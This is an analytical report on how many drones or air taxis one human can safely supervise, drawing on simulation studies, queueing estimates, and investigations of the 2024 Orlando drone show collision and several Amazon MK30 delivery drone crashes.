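A person supervising air taxis in busy airspace also has to talk to controllers, and cannot hold two radio conversations at once. In September 2022, twelve licensed pilots at Ames managed 4 or 12 simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. Each northbound flight required seven calls. The pilots averaged about 5,000 hours in crewed aircraft, but only three were certified to fly small drones. With 12 aircraft, they rated their workload near the top of the scale. Even with four aircraft, they often used the wrong call sign or frequency.

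Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, used recordings from this experiment to estimate what would happen with fleets in between. They timed 1,075 voice exchanges, which lasted about 14 seconds on average. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size to find out how often the aircraft would need a call. If calls arrive at random and keep the pilot busy for a share *ρ* of the time, queueing theory gives

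average wait = average call length × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

| Aircraft | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait for a call to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s |

Tripling the fleet makes the wait almost ten times as long because the pilot no longer has gaps in which to catch up. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

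Earlier research had found that people supervising several vehicles perform worse when they are busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time. On that basis, 6 to 10 aircraft would be suitable. Saephan and Sadler acknowledge that this range is rough. They assumed that the pilot needs no time to switch between aircraft. If the pilot needed a hypothetical three extra seconds per call to get oriented, the range would fall to 5 to 8. However, their formula also treats call lengths as much more variable than they were. A version that uses the measured variation gives an average wait of about 32 seconds with 12 aircraft. Neither version accounts for the supervisor's tasks other than talking on the radio.

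One way around the problem is to make fewer calls to controllers. In *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, Lacher (2025) described ideas for letting these aircraft fly largely without controllers' services, using technology to keep them apart from other traffic. An aircraft that needed a controller would get a dedicated remote pilot. Lacher states that this is neither a recommendation nor a consensus among the experts who discussed it.

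### Seventy-six delivery drones

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, has already automated most of this work. Its drones plan their own routes, check their own condition and respond to most problems without help. Its remote pilots watch for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and can pause the service. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested how many drones a pilot can supervise under these conditions.

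Seven Wing pilots took part at a company training facility, but the analysis covers only six because the simulator settings were wrong for one. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions over a simulated Dallas-Fort Worth. The first session had an average of 27 or 31 drones in the air, and the second had 76. Ten-minute periods of normal operation alternated with periods in which one crewed aircraft approached, then two, and finally the weather turned bad. Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscle activity, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

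The researchers had predicted workload with a model in which each extra aircraft adds less than the one before:

*w* = *a* × (1 + 0.5 × ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload from monitoring one aircraft and *n* is the number of aircraft. Increasing *n* from 30 to 76 raises *w* by about 17 per cent. With the unexpected events included, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger, so the pilots should have been overloaded in both sessions. But their measured workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse.

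Six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect of fleet size, and all of them supervised the larger fleet in their second session, when practice could have offset the extra workload. The questions about their awareness were also easy. Two of the three asked whether they expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes, and the right answer was nearly always "no". The third asked them to identify the most erratic nearby aircraft, and any crewed aircraft on the display counted as correct if no conflict was under way.

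Some pilots responded badly to the weather change, which was the event that required action. A text window that replaced Wing's normal weather tools switched to a report of high winds or low cloud, and the pilots should then have paused the service. They often took some time to notice. A few had still not paused it when the awareness questions came, roughly two and six minutes later, although they all knew approximately when to expect an update. Eye tracking showed that the pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of crewed traffic.

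The substitute display may have been partly to blame. Still, some pilots apparently did not see the report, so they did not use the single command that would have kept more drones from following others into bad weather. Pilots could miss important information even when their workload scores were normal.

Oregon State planned a second phase that would vary the size of the area, the density of the drones and the local geography, but no results from it appear to be public. The same researchers later studied certified pilots supervising four large aircraft fighting a simulated wildfire. According to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, the pilots had to follow spoken orders, acknowledge them by radio and send each aircraft its commands. They managed all four, but their performance fell when they had to avoid other traffic, most of all when two intruders appeared at once in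 distant places. This fits the Ames finding about simultaneous conflicts.

Pilots in one study had trouble with four aircraft, while another group had a normal workload with 76. Adams had earlier led research in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. In Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), Adams attributes changes in workload and performance to how much communication a job requires, not to the number of aircraft. The contrast between the wildfire and delivery studies supports this, although the two also differed in their displays, aircraft and participants.

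### How a caution about ten became a limit of four

NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia studies remote supervision with its own ground control station software, MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans). In January 2026, its researchers and colleagues at the Florida Institute of Technology presented their latest work. Aerospace America reported that they flew five small drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one. They then had operators supervise several aircraft in simulation. The operators consistently said that they could not monitor several aircraft at once, and that automation would have to handle the routine work so they could deal with emergencies.

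The researchers also showed operators static mock-ups of a display with 10 aircraft. The operators worried about the amount of information and expected to pay less attention to the rest of the station. The researchers concluded that going from 4 to 10 aircraft "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

This is a useful warning about one display. An operator can tell from a static picture whether a screen is cluttered, but not whether they would overlook a failing aircraft on it an hour into a shift. The published remarks also compare only four aircraft with ten, so the task could change anywhere between those numbers.

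Other people have stated the finding more firmly than the passages quoted from the paper do. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, told Aerospace America that the researchers had "indicated firmly that more than four aircraft would be problematic". In July the journalist Brinkmann described it as a NASA finding that monitoring more than four aircraft could overwhelm one person. The researchers may have been more definite in person, but the quoted passages support redesigning the display before trying ten aircraft rather than stopping at four. Michael Politowicz, who co-wrote the paper, said that the answer depends on what the operator has to do and may not carry over from one kind of operation to another.

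### Three air taxis for one supervisor

Wisk wants one person to supervise three of its pilotless air taxis. On 15 July 2026 it announced that it had tested this ratio in a simulation with NASA. According to Wisk (2026), the test linked its laboratory in Mountain View, California, to the control tower simulator at Ames. Wisk's supervisors directed flights between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 km apart, and talked to air traffic controllers who used their existing tools and procedures.

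The simulation lasted four days and included emergencies. Annie Cheng, a programme manager at Wisk, told Brinkmann that an aircraft might have to break off its approach and land somewhere else, and that a supervisor might face more than one emergency at a time. The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered the radio, how long tasks were delayed, how well supervisors understood the situation and how heavy they found the workload.

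Wisk said the test provided evidence that the 1:3 ratio is feasible, but its announcement gave no figures for these measures. It left out how many supervisors took part, how many emergencies they faced, whether they missed any, and how they performed with only one aircraft. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated.

The conclusion may well be right. Three aircraft is a modest number, and Saephan and Sadler estimated that radio calls for four air taxis would occupy the pilot only 28 per cent of the time. At Ames, though, pilots' workload ratings doubled when they went from one aircraft to three, and they responded most slowly when two aircraft needed them at once. The most useful results for Wisk to publish would therefore be those from overlapping emergencies, and it would take many such results to show that the arrangement is safe.

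### Staying alert when little happens

A supervisor can also have too little to do. Vigilance loss is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare signals as a watch goes on. Complacency is the tendency to check automation less carefully because it has nearly always been right. Both become more likely as the aircraft become more reliable. At a 2026 conference, Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticized current designs, arguing that aviation gives people the job of monitoring for rare failures, which they do badly (Aerospace America, *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, 2026). Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial operators in 1983.

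Adding aircraft could help with this up to a point. Suppose an air taxi needs urgent help once every 1,000 flight hours and a supervisor works 1,500 hours a year. The supervisor would handle one or two emergencies a year with one aircraft, and four or five with three. They would get more practice and have more reason to stay alert, but the chance of two emergencies at once would also rise.

None of the experiments shows how people cope with such long waits. The Ames pilots met five encounters with traffic in 40 minutes, and something unexpected happened in half of the ten-minute periods in the Wing study, so both groups had good reason to expect trouble soon. The weather change in the Wing study came closest to testing vigilance, and some pilots missed it within the hour.

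Workload scores do not fill the gap, because a low score can mean that a person has the situation under control or has lost track of it. According to Aptima's summary, the Wing pilots' workload was lowest when two crewed aircraft approached, yet their awareness of the situation fell. An operator could learn more by simulating faults without warning during ordinary shifts and recording how long supervisors take to respond. The supervisor's display would have to ensure that a drill could not hide a real failure.

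### Better displays and vibrating vests

Xu and colleagues tried to keep supervisors informed with a mixed-reality headset that shows each drone's position in a miniature three-dimensional city. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used it for seven minutes with each fleet size. The researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

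| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for awareness of the drones' status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness. Their figures suggest that the limit is below 10, since almost all of the decline came between 5 and 10 drones. One pilot said that five drones would be comfortable in the real world and ten would be "pushing it".

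The fleet's total output, calculated by multiplying points per drone by the number of drones, still rose from about 198 to 382 to 482. A company that looked only at output would choose 15 drones, even though supervisors knew much less about what each one was doing. Several pilots adapted to the largest fleet by responding only to alerts. This works if the alerts are reliable, but it makes it hard for the pilot to catch a fault that does not trigger one.

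The pilots generally liked the headset display, but the experiment didn't compare it with an ordinary screen, so the results can't show whether the display helped them supervise more drones.

Another approach uses touch, which leaves the supervisor's eyes free. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University wear a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. In the aerial part of the experiment, participants monitored one simulated drone while up to three others converged on it from 14 possible positions. Vibrations on the back indicated the horizontal direction of a threat, and vibrations on the chest or abdomen showed whether it was above or below.

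Participants rated their own awareness at 16.0 on average with screens alone and at 21.5 with the vest, whether the screens were on or off. Their workload ratings did not change significantly. The result is promising for a cheap device, and unlike the headset study, this study included a direct comparison.

The study is weaker evidence that the vest would prevent accidents. The outcome measures were all self-ratings, and earlier research had linked this kind of rating more closely to people's confidence than to their knowledge. A sound also signaled the start of the hazard, about ten seconds into each trial, so participants never had to stay alert through a long quiet period. The simulation gave the vest the exact location of every threat. On a real flight, the vest could warn only of hazards that the drone's sensors had detected, so it would not help with a fault that the software had missed.

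### Sharing aircraft among a team

A team can deal with the second emergency that a lone supervisor has to keep waiting. In the invented fleet of 20 aircraft, a call has roughly a 16 per cent chance of finding the supervisor busy. Now suppose that two people share 40 aircraft, so that each still has 20 on average. The average number of calls in progress, *a*, is 40 × 5 ÷ 600 = 1/3, and the chance that a call finds both people busy is

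*a*² ÷ (2 + *a*) ≈ 0.05

Sharing cuts the chance of a wait by about two-thirds without adding staff. It doesn't help when a storm affects all 40 aircraft, and it works only if either person can take over any aircraft quickly.

Langley's researchers plan to have operators hand over an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it, according to Aptima's summary. Each handover would happen when the aircraft already has a problem, and at Nogales a handover between two consoles a few feet apart stopped a healthy engine. Operators could instead hand over their healthy aircraft and keep the faulty one, whose problem they already understand, but this would take more transfers.

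NASA set up the m:N working group to sort out such questions with government, industry and universities. Aptima, a research company, organises the meetings, and the group's members write papers to inform the FAA and standards bodies. DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (February 2026) reported that the group had become the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. Employees of Wisk and the delivery company DroneUp have helped to lead the group or its subgroups. They know the work well, but their employers stand to gain from higher ratios of aircraft to supervisors.

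The group has suggested that workload depends more on the number of exceptions that need a person than on the number of aircraft. Arithmetic supports this for emergencies, since 200 aircraft that each need help once in 100 hours produce as many calls as 20 aircraft that each need it once in 10 hours. But an operator has to learn the rate of exceptions from experience, and there is very little experience with a new aircraft.

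### The ratios in service

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* explains that the basic US rule for small drones does not allow one person to operate several at once, so operators need special permission. Saephan and Sadler counted five US companies that had certificates by November 2024 for m:N parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight in limited areas.

The ratios that these companies may use are hard to compare because the approved numbers are not readily available. Wing describes pilots at operations centres in Palo Alto and Dallas-Fort Worth who oversee many flights across whole service areas, but it does not give a maximum. The average of 76 drones in the Oregon State study came from experimental settings, where pilots had a larger area and more drones than in their normal work, and is not an approved ratio.

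The number of aircraft per pilot could also mislead, because the pilot's job differs between operations. One pilot had legal permission to run a show with 500 drones in Orlando in 2024, but those drones flew a rehearsed pattern over one site. A Wing pilot covers a whole city but mainly has to decide when to pause deliveries. Wisk's supervisor would oversee aircraft carrying passengers and talk to air traffic controllers by radio, so even a long safe record with 30 parcel drones per pilot would be weak evidence that one person can supervise three air taxis.

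## The Orlando drone show of 2024: one pilot and 500 aircraft

In a drone show, software works out a path for every drone in advance. Once the show starts, the drones fly their paths and the pilot has little to do but watch. The pilot contributes to safety mostly before take-off, by telling the software where the show should be and checking that the drones are ready.

On 21 December 2024, at Lake Eola in downtown Orlando, nobody noticed several mistakes in that preparation. Drones collided shortly after take-off in front of about 25,000 people, according to WUSF's *FAA investigates Orlando drone show mishap that left 7-year-old hospitalized* (2024). One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

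Sky Elements, a Texas company, operated the show. The NTSB published a preliminary report within a month and a final report in September 2026. The preliminary report relied heavily on what the pilot and the company had said.

### The last minutes before take-off

Each drone had four propellers, measured about 27 cm across and weighed just under a kilogram. Sky Elements had laid out 500 of them in a grid on a small peninsula in the north-east corner of the lake. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five were not accepting their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime. They then rebooted the whole fleet to put it into "show ready" mode. All but two drones showed green. The crew took those two out of the show, and the countdown began.

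The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. As they lit up and moved towards the first picture of the show, they shifted position and height, and some collided. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience. The sky was clear and the wind was only 6 knots. According to the preliminary report, the file with the final flight paths had never been sent to the drones, and the show's centre was misaligned.

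In the final report, the misplaced centre became the main explanation. *NTSB* (Jordan, 2026), a news article on that report, says that the centre in the software was about 5 metres from its intended position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths and several crossed during take-off. When someone adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. If the other two were the ones that stayed on the ground, missing the change did no harm.

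The unsent file and the misplaced centre may be part of the same fault, if adjusting the centre produced new paths that never reached the drones. The NTSB may also have revised its first account, which it had marked as subject to change, after reading the drones' memory cards. Jordan does not mention the file.

A simplified example, with an invented spacing and assignment rule, shows how a misplaced centre can make drones cross. Suppose 25 drones stand in a row, 1 metre apart, and the software gives each one the nearest free starting point in the air. If the centre is in the right place, every drone rises straight up. If the centre is 5 metres too far along the row, 20 drones still have a starting point directly above them, but the five at one end must fly 25 metres, past all the others, to reach the points beyond the far end. The audience would hardly notice a picture 5 metres out of place,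 but the same error can send some drones through the rest of the group.

### Eighteen metres closer to the crowd

The misplaced centre helps explain why drones fell, but other settings affected how close they were to people. The show's heading was wrong by about 7 degrees, and Jordan reports that the misalignment moved the show about 18 metres towards the spectators. A rotation moves distant points further than near ones. If it accounted for the whole shift, the part of the show that moved 18 metres was at a distance from the pivot of

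18 ÷ (2 × sin 3.5°) ≈ 147 metres

The same error moves a drone 10 metres from the pivot by only about 1.2 metres. Someone looking at the launch grid could therefore easily have missed it, even though it mattered a great deal over the lake.

The show also had a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to contain stray drones. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the margin between the planned show and this boundary from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old figure, so a stray drone could go 4 metres further than the company intended before reaching the fence. Together with the 18-metre shift caused by the heading, this could have put the fence up to 22 metres too close to the audience.

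The fence did not protect against the wrong heading because it moved with the show. According to the NTSB, the fence was too close to the audience because of the 7-degree rotation. If the company had fixed a second boundary to surveyed points on the ground, the software could have checked the planned paths against it and blocked the launch.

The company's contract with the city required it to fly over the lake, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*. Drones can fall more safely over water, but these took off from land and began colliding before they had formed the first picture. The NTSB counted about 48 drones as affected and believed that five of them remained in the lake.

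### What the green display left out

After the reboot, the pilot could see that the drones were on the network and that their systems were green. Green presumably meant that the drone itself was working. If the preliminary report is right that the final flight paths were missing, it cannot have meant that the drone held the correct file. The crew had spent the last minutes before launch getting the fleet to show green, so they could easily have taken it as proof that they had solved the problem.

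Checking the file's contents would have been more useful. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The station could request the hash of each drone's file and compare it with the hash of the approved version. This would reveal a missing or outdated file in seconds, even among 500 drones.

It would not reveal a mistake in the approved version, since every drone could hold a perfect copy of the wrong instructions. Someone has to compare the settings with the site and the company's current standards to catch that. Part of this comparison could also be automatic. The drones use satellite positioning to fly the show, so the software could average their positions on the ground and warn the pilot if the result was 5 metres from the show's centre.

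| Fault | Green status | Each drone's file compared with the approved one | Settings compared with the site and company standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final flight paths not sent | Missed | Would catch it | Would miss it |
| Two drones without the adjusted centre | Not known | Would catch it | Would miss it |
| Centre 5 metres off | Missed | Would miss it | Would catch it |
| Heading 7 degrees off | Missed | Would miss it | Would catch it |
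| Fence margin of 5 metres instead of 1 | Missed | Would miss it | Would catch it |

The pilot told the NTSB that the day's preparation had included making sure all the show computers had the same, up-to-date software. His laptop still had the old fence margin, so this check was incomplete, or at least did not cover the fence. Comparing the computers with one another would not have revealed the error if they all had the old margin.

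### Letting the show go on

After drones began to fall, the pilot watched the others directly and through the telemetry at the ground control station. He could have paused the show, but he decided it was safest to let it finish because of the steps needed to pause it and recover the airborne drones, and because of their assigned flight paths. The remaining drones, about 450, completed the show and landed without further incident.

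Pausing a fleet does not get it out of the air. The drones presumably hover, using up their batteries, until each has a safe way down. Among 450 drones there are

450 × 449 ÷ 2 = 101,025

pairs that could in principle collide, although only drones fairly near each other are likely to. The planned ending already had a route to the ground for every drone, whereas a pause in the middle would have required the crew to bring them down from wherever they happened to be. Switching off all the motors would have been quicker, but it would have dropped more than 400 kg of drones at once.

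The pilot's decision was reasonable given what he could see, but the uneventful landing is only weak evidence that it was right. He apparently did not know that the show was 18 metres too close to the crowd, and after the collisions he had reason to doubt that the drones were following the right paths. Both facts would have strengthened the case for a pause. A simulation starting from the logged positions of the surviving drones could test his judgement, as the WK050 inquiry tested the decision to cut a Watchkeeper's engine.

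Stopping would have been much easier a minute earlier, during the countdown, when it would have meant a short wait for the audience. The uneven layers at take-off were a visible warning, but by then the drones were about to start moving sideways. At that point, the software could hold every drone a few metres above the grid, compare its position with the plan, and land it straight back down if they did not match. This would give the supervisor a simple stop command while the drones were still above their own landing places.

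### What the memory cards settled

Each drone recorded its flight data on an SD card. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their cards to the NTSB's Vehicle Recorder Laboratory in Washington. Police recovered one more drone, which also went to the NTSB. Together with the five presumed lost in the lake, these add up to about 48 drones, or roughly one in ten of those that took off.

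The five missing cards probably didn't hinder the investigation much. The wrong heading affected the whole fleet, so investigators could look for it in dozens of other records. The loss would have mattered more if a fault in a single drone had started the collisions and that drone had sunk.

The NTSB did not travel to the scene, and Sky Elements collected most of the evidence and did the first analysis. According to the preliminary report, the company discovered the 7-degree rotation when it reviewed the aircraft logs. The company had an interest in the result, because people first blame a wrong setting on the person who entered it. But the finding did not make the company look good either, and the final report describes the same heading error and fence margin.

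The settings and the drones' movements could be established from the records, and video confirmed the uneven take-off. The account of the last five minutes depends much more on what the pilot said. It includes the drones that failed to accept their data, the reboot, the green display and his reasons for letting the show continue.

The display matters most for deciding who was at fault. The pilot bears more of the responsibility if it showed a warning that he overlooked, and less if everything was green, as it was according to the preliminary report, because the station then gave him false reassurance. A saved copy of the screen would have shown which was the case, but it would not have explained why he had the centre in the wrong place.

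### Pilot, company and regulator

Jordan reports that the NTSB identified the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. The NTSB also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for someone else to verify critical settings before a launch. Without such a check, the mistakes in the centre, the heading, the drone updates and the fence went undetected. Jordan reports no finding against the FAA.

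It is fair to hold the pilot partly responsible. He was in charge of the settings and could have checked them, so he had more control over the outcome than the people Elish had in mind when she wrote about moral crumple zones. But at least three settings were wrong that evening, so naming one as the cause makes the accident look like a single slip. The company had left one person to find them all, with minutes to go and a malfunctioning fleet.

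A second person helps only if they check independently. Suppose a pilot overlooks a wrong setting in one show out of 100. If a colleague measures the site separately and misses errors just as often, both will overlook the setting in about one show out of 10,000. If the colleague only asks whether the pilot has finished the checklist, the error will still go unnoticed in close to one show out of 100.

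After the accident, the company first proposed more time on site, more training, and an on-call system in which the chief pilot or a second-in-command verifies that the pilot has completed all the necessary steps. Such a check could have missed the error at Orlando, where the pilot could truthfully have said that he had entered a centre and a heading. FOX 35 Orlando reported a stronger rule, under which two licensed pilots independently confirm the pre-flight steps. This should work better if they check the numbers entered against the site.

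The company described the accident as a one-off, according to FOX 35 Orlando. Its logs from earlier shows could show whether it was. If those shows had also flown with the centre a few metres off or with outdated fence settings, but without an accident, the company's procedures were the larger problem. If the earlier shows were set up correctly, the pilot's performance that evening was unusual, and the NTSB's emphasis on him would be easier to defend.

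The FAA had permitted the show. The agency reviews each application for the waiver that a drone show needs, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Probes Holiday Drone Show Accident That Injured a Boy in Florida* (2024). DroneDJ's *Misaligned drones, tech failures* (2025) reported that the FAA suspended the company's waiver after the accident. A paperwork review could not have caught a centre that was 5 metres off on the night, but the FAA could have required an independent check of the settings as a condition of the waiver.

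## Amazon's delivery drones: tracing a crash to software from its logs

The drones at Orlando flew paths that a person had set before take-off, so investigators could compare the settings with the site. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone relies more on software. It takes off, flies to a customer's yard, drops a package from about 13 feet and flies back to land. The software has to determine how high the drone is, whether the air ahead is clear and whether the drone has reached the ground. Several MK30s have crashed after the software got one of these wrong or never checked it. Amazon designs the aircraft, writes the software and runs the flights, so it holds most of the evidence.

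### Motors off at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 was returning to its pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. At 217 feet above the ground, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Both drones used lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting, false lidar readings caused the software to wrongly register a landing. Two Watchkeeper drones had also crashed after false touchdown detections, in 2014 and 2015.

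Nobody on the ground could have saved the first drone once the motors stopped. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet (66 metres) takes

√(2 × 66 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 3.7 seconds

A supervisor had more time to act on the second drone, but no obvious way to save it. The supervisor could have delayed its landing, but it had to land before its battery ran out, presumably using the same lidar and software. Amazon had a better chance to save it before take-off, when it could have flown one drone with the new software and waited for it to land. Still, Amazon was testing a software change on a closed range, which is the right place to find such a fault.

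The previous model, the MK27, might have survived the same false reading. It had one lidar sensor and two squat switches, metal prongs that push in when the drone touches the ground. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the MK27's software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors agreed. At 217 feet nothing presses on the prongs, so a false lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing.

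Amazon called this account misleading. Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Switches can fail, which is why Thales kept one out of the Watchkeeper's landing logic, but a two-out-of-three vote tolerates one failed sensor. The MK30's replacement for the switches did not prevent two shutdowns in four minutes. Amazon has since combined several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause a crash. The FAA approved the changes in March 2025.

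According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB found that the probable cause of one of the crashes was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power. The probable cause does not mention a pilot. The second crash supports the finding, because a broken sensor could easily explain one crash but is unlikely to explain two in four minutes.

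It is less clear why the lidar readings were wrong. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) also described a change that made the lidar more sensitive. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* pointed out that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both accounts could be right, because a weather station can miss a light shower at a nearby test site. If the logs kept the original lidar reflections and not just the calculated height, they might show whether rain was the cause, because raindrops close to the sensor scatter light differently from solid ground.

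### "Aircraft control - Pilot"

Two months later, Amazon tested how an MK30 would cope with several problems at once. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to rock and crashed.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft system's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. Its findings also include "Aircraft control - Pilot" as a personnel issue, although the report describes no command from the pilot and attributes the descent to the aircraft's own detection of the drone. The code may be the closest match in a list designed for aircraft with pilots on board, but a researcher who counted accidents by code would record this one as human error.

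The report also does not explain why the MK30 took off again, an omission that weakens its account of the accident more than the wrong code does. The software may have failed to register the landing, or it may have registered the landing and started the next step of the delivery. Amazon's log could probably show which happened, but the NTSB did not travel to the scene, and its published narrative relies on what the company reported.

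A British investigation the same year assigned the cause more carefully. A Phoenix Wings Orca cargo drone shut down in flight as it approached a landing site beside a hospital in Coventry on 25 March 2025. The AAIB found that a software bug had combined with a mismatch between the controls of two remote pilots. The safety pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm" at takeoff. As at Nogales, someone had left a control in the wrong position and the system had not prevented the consequences, but this time the official cause included both failures.

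### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same stationary crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports, a website independent of the NTSB, has copied the factual narratives for both collisions. The times below come from its *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

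| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop at about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to descend from about 200 feet |
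| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned the surroundings from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane had been standing for at least an hour and 49 minutes when the first drone hit it, and the next scan was about two hours away. A more careful scan at 06:58 would have helped only if someone had noticed the folded crane and asked what it was for.

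A supervisor would have struggled to save the first drone even with a live picture from it. The MK30 cruises at about 67 mph, or 30 metres per second. The pilots whom Rorie and colleagues tested took about 12 seconds to respond to a conflict after an alert, and in that time the drone would have flown 360 metres. The supervisor would have had to spot a lattice boom from well beyond that distance.

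The second drone left the delivery centre seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data stopped. The published narratives do not include when Amazon's staff noticed that the first drone was missing, so it would be unfair to conclude that a supervisor wasted those seven minutes. A rule that no aircraft follows a route on which another has just disappeared would have kept the second drone on the ground, even if nobody knew about the crane. Software could apply this rule automatically. It would delay some deliveries after harmless radio failures, but an MK30 flies for about 13 minutes on its longest return trip, so a drone that had only lost its link would soon be back.

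The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' group, cited the crashes as evidence of a systemic problem. The second crash is strong evidence of a systemic problem, though more in Amazon's procedures than in the drones' sensors, because the second drone was allowed to take off under those procedures.

Gizmodo reported that Amazon's own review found no fault in the drones or their technology, and that the company added visual inspections for cranes. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that the company was preparing to fly again two days after the accident, while the federal investigations were still open. Whether a drone that hits a crane is faulty depends on its specification. If Amazon relied on ground crews to keep the route clear, the drones worked as designed and the inspections failed. But according to FLYING,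 the drone should break off and look for a clear place to land when it meets an unexpected obstacle. By that description, the drones should have reacted to the crane, unless Amazon never expected them to detect that kind of obstacle in cruise.

The second drone's software may have detected an obstacle and started an emergency landing before the drone reached the boom, or the drone may have hit the boom at 200 feet and fallen, with its momentum carrying it past the crane. The crane operator estimated that both drones struck at 150 to 165 feet, which supports an early descent, but the first drone's data ended at 200 feet, and a person looking up at a boom can easily misjudge its height by 40 feet. A fall after impact seems more likely. Acceleration data would probably settle the question, because only a collision would produce a sudden jolt. Investigators had the data from both recovered drones,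 but the published narratives give only times, positions and heights.

### A cable in Michigan

On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, an entry in a register of robot accidents, uses press reports to describe the crash that followed. As the drone climbed away, it hit a fiber-optic cable and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's garage or shed, tangled in power lines, and the electricity company DTE had to cut the power to remove it. Nobody was hurt.

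Reports differ on what the drone hit. Javed and Schwartz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, report that it hit the fibre-optic cable first. CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* gives DTE's account that the drone crashed after getting tangled in an electric line. The drone may have hit both as it fell. The FAA is investigating. Three days after the crash, the NTSB was still gathering information, according to Carmody (2026) in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*.

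No published evidence yet shows whether the drone's sensors picked up the cable. A thin cable is difficult for a camera to see. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a cable one centimetre thick would be about two pixels wide at 5 metres and one pixel wide at 10 metres. Amazon's cameras may be better. The cable may have barely appeared in the image, or the software may have failed to recognise it or misjudged its distance. Wind could also have pushed the drone into a cable that the software had planned to avoid.

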